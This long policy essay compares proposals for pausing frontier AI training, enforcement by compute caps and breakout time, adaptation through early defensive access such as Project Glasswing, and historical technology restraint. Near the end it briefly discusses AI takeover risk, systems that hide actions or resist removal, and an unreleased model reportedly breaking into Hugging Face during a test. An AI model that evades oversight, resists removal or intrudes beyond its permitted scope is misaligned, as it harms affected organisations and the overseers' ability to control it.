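| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site with its own power infrastructure | 3 hours |
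| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a fairly small building | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 117 days |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | Almost nothing | 2 years |

Satellites can reliably spot facilities with about 10,000 H100 chips or more if nobody is hiding them. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is thin evidence, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that tried to hide a facility might conceal 10,000 chips or even 100,000.

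Records of chip purchases help, but they leave a large gap. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites might miss a facility with 1,000 H100s, which could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. In a year it could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, somewhat more than the estimated total for GPT-4. The draft therefore depends heavily on sales records and whistleblowers, at least until inspectors have found the existing chips.

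A looser cap would be much easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with specific limits, which differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre would each set the limit at 10^27. A hidden facility with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which gives inspectors much longer to find it. But a cap that high also permits much more capable models, and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous one would need.

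### How better algorithms erode the cap

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Sixteen of them, the most that anyone could keep without declaring them, would therefore manage

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years. Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume faster arithmetic and 50% utilization. Either way, the limit on chips supports the limit on training quite well, because someone with 16 undeclared chips would need years to exceed the training limit.

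Falling compute requirements weaken this protection. If they fall threefold a year, which is the rate Scher and colleagues use, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP when the agreement starts soon comes within reach of 16 chips:

| Years after the agreement starts | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months |
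| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 1 week |

After a little over four years, the run falls below 10^22 FLOP and no longer needs approval. That may not matter for this model, since the drafters set the limit at 10^24 because they thought models of that size were safe. It matters more for a model that needs 10^26 FLOP at the start. Developers could train an equivalent within the 10^24 limit after about four years, and without approval after a little over eight.

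Cheaters could also finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms before they start training. A group with 16 hidden chips would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. If it waited 5.7 years, it could train an equivalent model in another 11 months, for a total of less than seven years. If algorithms improved by only 30% a year, the fastest combination of waiting and training would take about 22 years.

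This is why the draft includes research restrictions, which are probably its most controversial part. Without them, the cap would become ineffective within a decade. The technical body could keep lowering the thresholds, but each reduction would require inspectors to find smaller groups of chips, and they already have trouble finding groups of 1,000. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

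They think governments could enforce a research ban because few people do this work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This would probably stop large projects, and ending open publication would slow everyone down. The ban would be much less effective against three people with a good idea and ordinary computers, as they more or less concede.

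The ban also assumes that research requires human researchers. If a permitted model can do much of the work, inspectors would have to check what everyone asks it to do, not just count people. A commenter on *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026) argues that letting people keep using today's models during a pause, as some campaigners promise, makes prohibited activity harder to spot.

### Breakout time

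The MIRI draft sets its limits in FLOP. A proposal that circulated before President Trump's summit with President Xi in September 2026 would start instead from breakout time, the time a capable group would need to get from what the rules permit to something gravely dangerous. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb.

A harmless model could still be too close to a dangerous one. If someone could get from the permitted model to the dangerous one in two months, inspectors might not notice in time. The proposal therefore aims to make this interval, called the breakout time, two to three years long. Its author expects estimates of breakout time to be poor, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months.

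Suppose a dangerous model requires 10^27 FLOP to train. At the speeds used in the MIRI draft, a country that expelled the inspectors and seized a data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish the training run in about 117 days. To keep that country two years from finishing, an agreement could leave it only about 16,000 such chips, or about 5,300 if algorithms became three times as efficient. Scher and colleagues note that destroying the chips and closing the factories might extend the breakout time to a decade or more, but they think monitoring can work without giving up all the benefits of the chips.

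Regulators can see the trade-offs more clearly with breakout time than with a fixed cap, because stricter limits on chips would allow more capable models, and vice versa. But breakout time is harder to measure, because inspectors can count chips but would have to guess how far a permitted model is from a dangerous one. AI models that help with research could also shorten that distance unpredictably.

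The proposal goes further than most by suggesting that companies delete some existing models, including GPT-6 and Anthropic's most recent Mythos and Fable models. Deletion would work only for closed models. A group that wanted to break out of the agreement could still start from the best open-weight model, so deletion would push its starting point back only a few months.

### Cheating, surveillance and what happens afterwards

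Critics expect rivals to cheat. The MIRI agreement is designed for governments that suspect each other of cheating, so it would let American and Chinese intelligence agencies check each other independently and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A large secret project needs many people, any of whom might talk.

The drafters also argue that any gain from cheating is illusory, because a superintelligence would kill the people who built it along with everyone else. This would strongly deter governments that believed it. But a government that thought it could control a superintelligence would expect to gain enormously from building one, and it would be most tempted to cheat when its rivals had stopped. Detection therefore has to be good enough to deter governments that don't share the drafters' fears.

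Another objection is that enforcement would require intrusive surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers in their draft, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse for freedom because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They also point out that the United States already has two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

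The objection is fairly weak for large data centres. Inspectors can measure power use without reading anyone's data, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents automatic monitoring of chips as a minimally invasive option for regulators. The objection is much stronger for the research ban, which requires governments to monitor what particular scientists work on and whom they work for. It would be stronger still if algorithms improved so much that ordinary computers became dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor such computers, and say it would be wrong to try.

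Some critics worry that a pause would end in a sudden jump. If companies kept buying chips and improving algorithms during the pause, they could train a far more powerful model as soon as it ended, and nobody would have experience with the models in between. Suppose the world's stock of chips doubled every year for five years and algorithms improved threefold a year. A developer could then use 32 × 243, or almost 7,800 times, as much effective compute as before. Even a much smaller jump would be dangerous.

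The MIRI draft reduces this risk by restricting algorithm and chip research and allowing limits on chip production. Before leaving, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. But a country determined to leave might refuse, as North Korea did when it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and carried on building weapons. The draft also mentions stronger options, such as switches that could let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. A pause that freezes only the largest training runs would be much more exposed to this objection than one that also restrains chips and research.

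The last objection is that governments don't want any of this. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will did not exist in 2025. They reply that leaders would develop it if they understood the danger, and that governments could begin with less demanding steps. The first claim is hard to test. Leaders might understand the arguments and still think the risk is small, or that their own country would handle superintelligence better than its rivals. Plan A has the same problem, and one reader in the discussion thread thought much of it too strange to persuade politicians.

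The smaller steps are more promising because they are useful even if no treaty follows. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start tracking chips, fund research into verification and set up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. Some of this work also has to come before a treaty, since they think it could take two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring that a capable government couldn't defeat.

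### Diplomacy by the end of 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* called it unlikely that the United States and China would slow down to adopt them. Later that year tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

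Governments have been more cautious. At their June 2026 summit in France, the G7 leaders promised closer coordination on advanced AI, as News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. Such access also matters for a future agreement, because the MIRI draft relies partly on offering chips and AI services to persuade reluctant countries to join.

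On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appears on the Finnish president's website. Its 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission, and include both Finland's president and its prime minister. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore also signed, but nobody from the United States or China did.

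They ask companies to accept compulsory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The appeal doesn't mention a pause or any limit on compute. Testing before deployment can prevent a release but not the training of a dangerous model, and a meeting called after a model has crossed a threshold comes too late to prevent its creation. Still, an institution that could verify what developers are doing would be useful for a stricter agreement later. The signatories also include countries with influence over the supply of chips, such as the Netherlands, where ASML is based and whose prime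 minister signed.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI. Scher and colleagues outline six stages leading to their proposed agreement. The first includes talks of this kind, a joint declaration, and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, the two governments would notify each other before large training runs. Negotiations over a cap on training would begin only in the third.

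## Adapting to AI capabilities that will spread

A cap on training is probably years away, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Many people therefore expect dangerous capabilities to spread before any treaty can stop them, and want to use the time before then to limit the harm those capabilities can do. For example, they want to fix software flaws before attackers find them, and to have DNA suppliers screen orders before a language model can guide an amateur through making a virus.

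### The case for planning on spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. The paper describes a chain of events in which somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on training and release act on the first two events, and adaptation acts on the other three.

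One of their examples is a criminal who uses a language model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to get into its computers. People can adapt to this in three ways:

- Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt or riskier for the attacker. The company could hide its employees' contact details, and governments could prosecute offenders.
- Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff to recognise such emails and let very few of them open sensitive files.
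- Remedy limits the damage afterwards. If the company keeps some false documents among the real ones, a buyer of the stolen files can't tell which to trust.

None of this depends on which model the criminal used or where it came from, which is the main attraction of adaptation when so many organisations can build models. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020. Bernardi and colleagues also point out that controls on capabilities hinder harmless users. For example, removing a model's knowledge of virology makes it less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

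Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a similar case in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She distinguishes between controlling the frontier, which only a few companies can reach, and controlling a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. The latter gets harder every year because the capability gets cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

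Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want governments to keep terrorists from getting AI they could misuse by tracking chips, securing model weights and requiring safeguards. She thinks trying to do this indefinitely would fail and also damage people's freedom. But she supports delaying the spread of a capability by a year or two, provided defenders use the time.

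Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risks, and that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse. The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium was a physical bottleneck.

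Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, puts more emphasis on new technology. He proposes defensive acceleration, which means speeding up the inventions that help defenders more than attackers. Bernardi and colleagues cite him when they recommend that governments encourage AI companies to build defensive systems.

Two veterans of environmental debates, who say they have no special expertise in AI, published an essay in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026. They take misuse seriously but not the idea of AI acting on its own motives. They think the necessary remedies are usually closer at hand and less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics suppose.

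These writers mostly agree about what defenders should do but disagree about what else is necessary. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to controls on AI itself. *Beyond the Binary* likewise says that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would have adaptation replace at least the most drastic of those efforts.

### The adaptation window

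The plan relies on the adaptation window, the period when only a few people can use a dangerous capability. During this time, everyone else can learn what attackers will soon be able to do. The developer gives defenders early access to the model so that they can find the weaknesses it could exploit and repair as many as possible. When the capability becomes widely available, it does less harm because fewer weaknesses remain.

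Toner calls the window an adaptation buffer. It can be lengthened if companies delay the capability's wide release or forecasters recognise sooner that it is coming. She noted in 2025 that OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. She took this to mean that the window for biology had already opened.

How much a window helps depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* months. After a window of *w* months, the share still exposed is

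0.5^(*w*/*h*)

If the window lasts five months and *h* is three, this is 0.5^(5/3), or 31%. If *h* is twelve, it is 75%. The table gives results for other speeds and for a window twice as long.

| Time to repair half of what remains | Exposed after 5 months | Exposed after 10 months | Time until 10% remain exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 0.1% | 3 months |
| 3 months | 31% | 10% | 10 months |
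| 6 months | 56% | 31% | 20 months |
| 12 months | 75% | 56% | 40 months |

Doubling the window has the same effect as doubling the speed of repair. A slow defender therefore can't expect much from a few months' delay. At the slowest speed in the table, extending the window from five months to ten still leaves more than half of the systems exposed.

The real figures would probably be worse. If defenders spend the first two months working out what to do, they have only three months left, and the exposed share rises from 31% to 50% at the faster speed and from 75% to 84% at the slower one. Some systems also never get repaired because their makers have gone out of business or nobody remembers they exist. If that is true of one system in ten, the 31% becomes 38%, and even a much longer window can't bring the figure below 10%.

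### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

The largest trial of early access so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Anthropic had judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding security flaws for general release, so it gave the model to about 50 organisations to check their own software. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

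The model found flaws very quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

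Repairs to open-source software were much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic said fixes took two weeks on average, but this presumably covers only the flaws already fixed. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

The number of unpatched flaws tripled between May and November. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quotes Anthropic's totals for flaws of every severity on 22 May as 1,596 reported and 97 patched. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) put them at 5,087 reported and 629 patched. The patched share had doubled, but only from 6% to 12%.

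These totals give a rough estimate of the speed of repair, if we generously assume that all 629 patches were for flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May. The number of those flaws still open would then have fallen from 1,499 to 967 in a little over five months, a rate that would halve it in about eight and a half months. At that speed, two-thirds of the flaws would still be open at the end of a five-month window. Actual repair could be faster, since Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch and maintainers may reasonably ignore trivial flaws. It could also be much slower, because some of the patches were surely for flaws reported later.

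VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with the 217 that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, and calls this a staggering failure. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the larger number includes every crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anybody checked them, so the comparison makes the repair rate look far too low. VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws, makes a better point about the quality of Anthropic's reports. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service because they did not describe vulnerabilities.

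VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and suggests that the danger was exaggerated. The finding doesn't show this, because one would also expect few exploited flaws if the programme had worked and defenders had fixed them first. It is also weak evidence that the programme worked, because attackers never use the great majority of known flaws.

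Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thinks something is "fishy" about the data. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic had already argued that publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix would help attackers. Both positions are reasonable, and an auditor with access to the private reports could settle some of the argument. Nobody has measured how many attacks the programme prevented.

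### Faster patching

The results suggest that early access works best for organisations that own their code and can pay people to repair it. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that uses a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference to these companies fixing their own software. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, including nearly 1,100 that month, compared with about 100 a month the year before.

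Volunteers can't expand their work like this. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused all its security work from 17 September to 6 October to give people a rest. Gascón (2026) says in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript software.

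Governments and companies have started to help. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme meant to become a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Companies and foundations announced at least five similar projects between May and July. It is too early to say how much any of them has sped up repairs. Paying maintainers seems the most obviously useful step, given where the delay is.

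A patch protects nobody until people install it. In mid-October the developers of Linux changed four lines of code to fix a flaw that could let an attacker take over some servers remotely. Hackaday reports that the popular Ubuntu version of Linux and Red Hat's version were still vulnerable on 31 October, with fixes in progress. One researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that attackers might be able to reach and saw signs that somebody was already looking for them. A public fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so the period just after its release can be the most dangerous.

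Defenders can start with the flaws that attackers are already using. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 were on the US cybersecurity agency's list of those that attackers had used. In November the agency gave federal bodies three days to fix one such flaw. Prioritising these flaws makes the backlog far less alarming, but a flaw gets onto the list only after attackers have used it against someone. Cheap AI could also lead attackers to use many flaws that were previously not worth the effort.

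### Biological misuse

Biological defence can't rely on patches, because nobody can send a repair to every human body overnight. The attacker's task is harder too, since instructions for making a virus are useless without laboratory skills, equipment and materials. Monitoring the materials becomes more important as models spread. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that when powerful models run on local hardware, nobody can notice that a user is working on a weapon. A DNA supplier might still notice from what the user orders.

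Toner suggests four kinds of measure, while stressing that she is not a biosecurity expert.

The earliest safeguard is screening DNA orders. Many laboratories buy custom-made DNA from companies that can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to American screening rules, but they covered only buyers with federal research money. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025 and that May told officials to revise or replace the rules. The main weakness of partial screening is that an attacker can choose the supplier. Even if companies with 95% of the market screen their orders, a careful terrorist will go to the other 5%.

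Disease surveillance reduces the harm from an attack that gets past screening. Suppose cases of a new disease double every five days. If doctors or sewage tests detect it 15 days sooner, there will be an eighth as many cases to trace and isolate. Surveillance works the same way for natural outbreaks, so governments have a reason to pay for it even if they doubt that terrorists will ever use AI.

Stockpiles of masks and other protective equipment help against many diseases, including new ones. Vaccines are more specific. The United States keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, but an engineered virus might need a new vaccine. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast. Toner therefore favours medical countermeasures that work against whole groups of pathogens, such as broad-spectrum antivirals,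 and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine.

*Beyond the Binary* adds measures to stop a model's advice from becoming a physical threat. Governments would tighten protections for sensitive biological databases and oversee purchases of laboratory equipment more closely. They would set up teams to monitor and respond to AI incidents, and would run exercises that combine a cyberattack with a biological one. International bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could help countries share methods for assessing threats.

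Biology has had no trial like Project Glasswing in software to show how quickly defenders can close the gaps. Most of these measures require laws, factories or international agreements, so governments seem unlikely to complete them in five months. If Toner is right that the window had opened by early 2025, governments have already had much longer than that.

### Attacks that are too expensive to stop

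Defending 95% of targets helps much more against some threats than others. If 95% of hospitals repair a flaw, ransomware gangs can attack only the remaining 5%, and the total harm falls a lot. A contagious virus released in one badly defended city could still spread to every other city. This is why Scher and colleagues at MIRI doubt that people can adapt to biological attacks.

Supporters of adaptation can reply that defences which are inadequate alone can be much stronger together. Suppose screening stops 80% of attempts and early detection contains half of the rest. Only 10% of attempts then cause a large outbreak. But these numbers are invented, and the defences may fail together, because an attacker skilled enough to evade screening may also design a virus that is hard to detect. Even 10% is very high when a single success could kill millions.

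Toner accepts that catastrophic attacks might still get through. For such cases, her approach and that of Bernardi and colleagues allow developers to delay a release or keep particular knowledge out of a model. That seems reasonable, because a narrow control on virology barely affects ordinary users, whereas a failed biological defence could kill millions of people. These measures are harder to reconcile with a policy that relies almost exclusively on resilience.

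### Windows that are shorter than institutions need

Bernardi and colleagues admit that societies often adapt slowly. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They also warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage could be permanent. Gold Eagle began about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is quick for a government but would take up more than half of a five-month window.

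One way to adapt is to start before the capability exists. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, were already funding work on automated software defence in 2024 because they expected AI to get better at finding flaws. Another way is to take precautions that work whatever the flaw is and don't depend on a particular patch arriving in time. For example, Anthropic recommends requiring more than a password to log in, choosing safer default settings and keeping detailed logs.

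More seriously, the repair work may never end, because each new model finds flaws that the previous one missed. In October OpenAI had an unreleased model look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. According to Hackaday, it produced 948 working ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine, at about $1,279 each. If models found 1,000 new flaws a month and maintainers repaired half the backlog every three months, the backlog would settle at about 4,300 flaws. If repairing half took twelve months, it would settle at about 17,300.

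Anthropic expects that developers will eventually use such models to catch flaws before releasing software, which would reduce the number of new ones. The present backlog would then be part of a difficult but temporary transition. But if better models keep finding new kinds of flaws in old code, defenders will have to keep fixing them indefinitely. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

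### An AI system as the attacker

Toner says her argument doesn't cover the risk of AI systems taking over. She writes that people have long experience with criminals using new tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a loss of control, but mainly to a gradual one, in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions because AI makes them more cheaply. They suggest limiting automation in important roles, requiring human approval and removing AI systems that make harmful decisions. These rules are sensible for institutions that are still in charge, but they would do less against a system that hid what it was doing or resisted removal.

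The Breakthrough Journal essay dismisses most of this worry. It calls misalignment an incoherent idea because people don't agree on what AI should want, and it notes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards before the Hugging Face break-in. The point about safeguards is fair, but disagreement about what AI should want isn't enough to make the idea incoherent. People who disagree about ethics can still agree that an agent shouldn't break into a company during a test.

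Some defences work against both people and AI agents. A repaired server is harder for either to break into, and a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order whether a person or a program placed it. But early access assumes that defenders have a better model than attackers. If the most capable model is itself the attacker, defenders have no stronger model to use against it, and they may have no time to prepare. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could have used the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face break-in to prepare for that attack.

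## What past attempts to hold back technologies show

People often argue for adapting to AI on the grounds that nobody has ever held back a useful technology for long. Suleyman's claim that containment is not possible rests partly on this reading of history. Other writers have found dozens of technologies that people could have built or spread but didn't. Both sides have some real examples, but their lists are less reliable than they look.

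### How cases get onto the lists

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, looked for every large-scale technology ban that a nation, culture or religious group officially imposed in the last 1,000 years. In *The Futility of Prohibition* he reports finding only about 40. A few lasted for centuries, such as Ming China's ban on ships for exploration, but later bans tended to be much shorter. Kelly concludes that a ban can postpone a technology but not eliminate it.

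Kelly's chart of how long bans lasted leaves out every ban that was still in force when he drew it, including any that had worked so far. A ban that began 20 years earlier could appear only if it had ended within those 20 years, so recent bans were bound to look short. Kelly also counts only official bans, so he misses technologies that people decided against without one.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas includes those decisions in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet version of the internet and a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas says his full list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more investigation. He and Kelly don't always agree on the facts. Kelly says Japan's shoguns outlawed guns for a century, and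 Maas says 250 years.

The list of 160 includes cases that were not examples of people holding back a technology. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas himself finds real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases.

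Critics object that people dropped many of the other technologies because they were expensive or didn't work well. Electric cars are a good example. They sold as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s. Maas attributes their decline to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the poor batteries of the time seem a much simpler explanation. Engineers' decision to give up a design that performs badly is little evidence of whether anyone would give up one that performs well, as they would have to with AI.

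Maas points to a bias in the other direction. When a government abandons a weapon because it is too risky, people may later assume that the weapon would never have worked. Technologies that nobody built also leave few records. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so counting cases can't settle the argument.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back for ethical reasons or because of harm to other people. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then pick the promising ones. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it can't show how often, because nobody is collecting the cases in which people went ahead. By October 2023 the researchers had investigated only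 three cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists land mines and ozone-destroying chemicals only as plausible cases.

The three cases are geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. American safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer, so they learned less about building them cheaply. Restraint can therefore keep a technology expensive, so cost and restraint are not always rival explanations.

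The main doubt about these cases is whether developers would have made much money by going ahead. Faster Covid vaccines could have saved many thousands of lives, but their makers would not necessarily have earned much more. AI developers can charge for their models, so they have a more direct financial incentive.

Successful restraint can also be a mistake. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She argues more broadly that slowing a technology out of caution is ordinary. She also thinks people worried about AI tend to treat any delay that can't last forever as worthless.

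### Before the capability exists

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

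They ended the pause and replaced it with precautions based on the estimated risk. Scientists would do riskier work in more secure laboratories, using bacteria too weak to survive outside, and would not do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

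As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, many of them depended on the same public funders, and colleagues would have noticed a forbidden experiment when someone tried to publish it. Scientists also gave up little, since the pause lasted about seven months and there was hardly any industry to protect. Genentech, which pioneered the commercial use of the technique, wasn't founded until 1976.

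Asilomar is the closest precedent for a pause on training more capable models, because the technique existed but the dangerous organisms did not yet. Grace suggests that AI laboratories could agree on Asilomar-style precautions, but they would be doing so much later in the life of their technology and with investors to answer to. Asilomar's organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the conference is little help in predicting what rival governments will do.

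### While only a few states have the weapon

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, the first and most ambitious plan to control nuclear weapons. An international authority would own or control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and America would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that one lesson researchers draw for AI is that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

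The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was a more modest bargain. The five states that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised to pursue disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections, and in return they could get help with civilian nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. In 2026 only nine do. By Maas's count, governments considered or started 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

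The treaty is only part of the reason nuclear weapons spread slowly. West Germany and Japan had less need of a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them, and other countries found the weapons too expensive. Still, the Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), which is sceptical of many export controls, calls the nuclear regime "genuinely effective at slowing proliferation".

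Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because making fissile material takes a large plant, but they can still miss things. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group, rather than inspectors, exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. Iran accepted limits in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions. It had been complying, but gradually stopped after the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions.

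Unlike the nuclear treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention banned the weapons for every member, including the great powers, but it lacked the nuclear treaty's inspections. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its military saw little use for them.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

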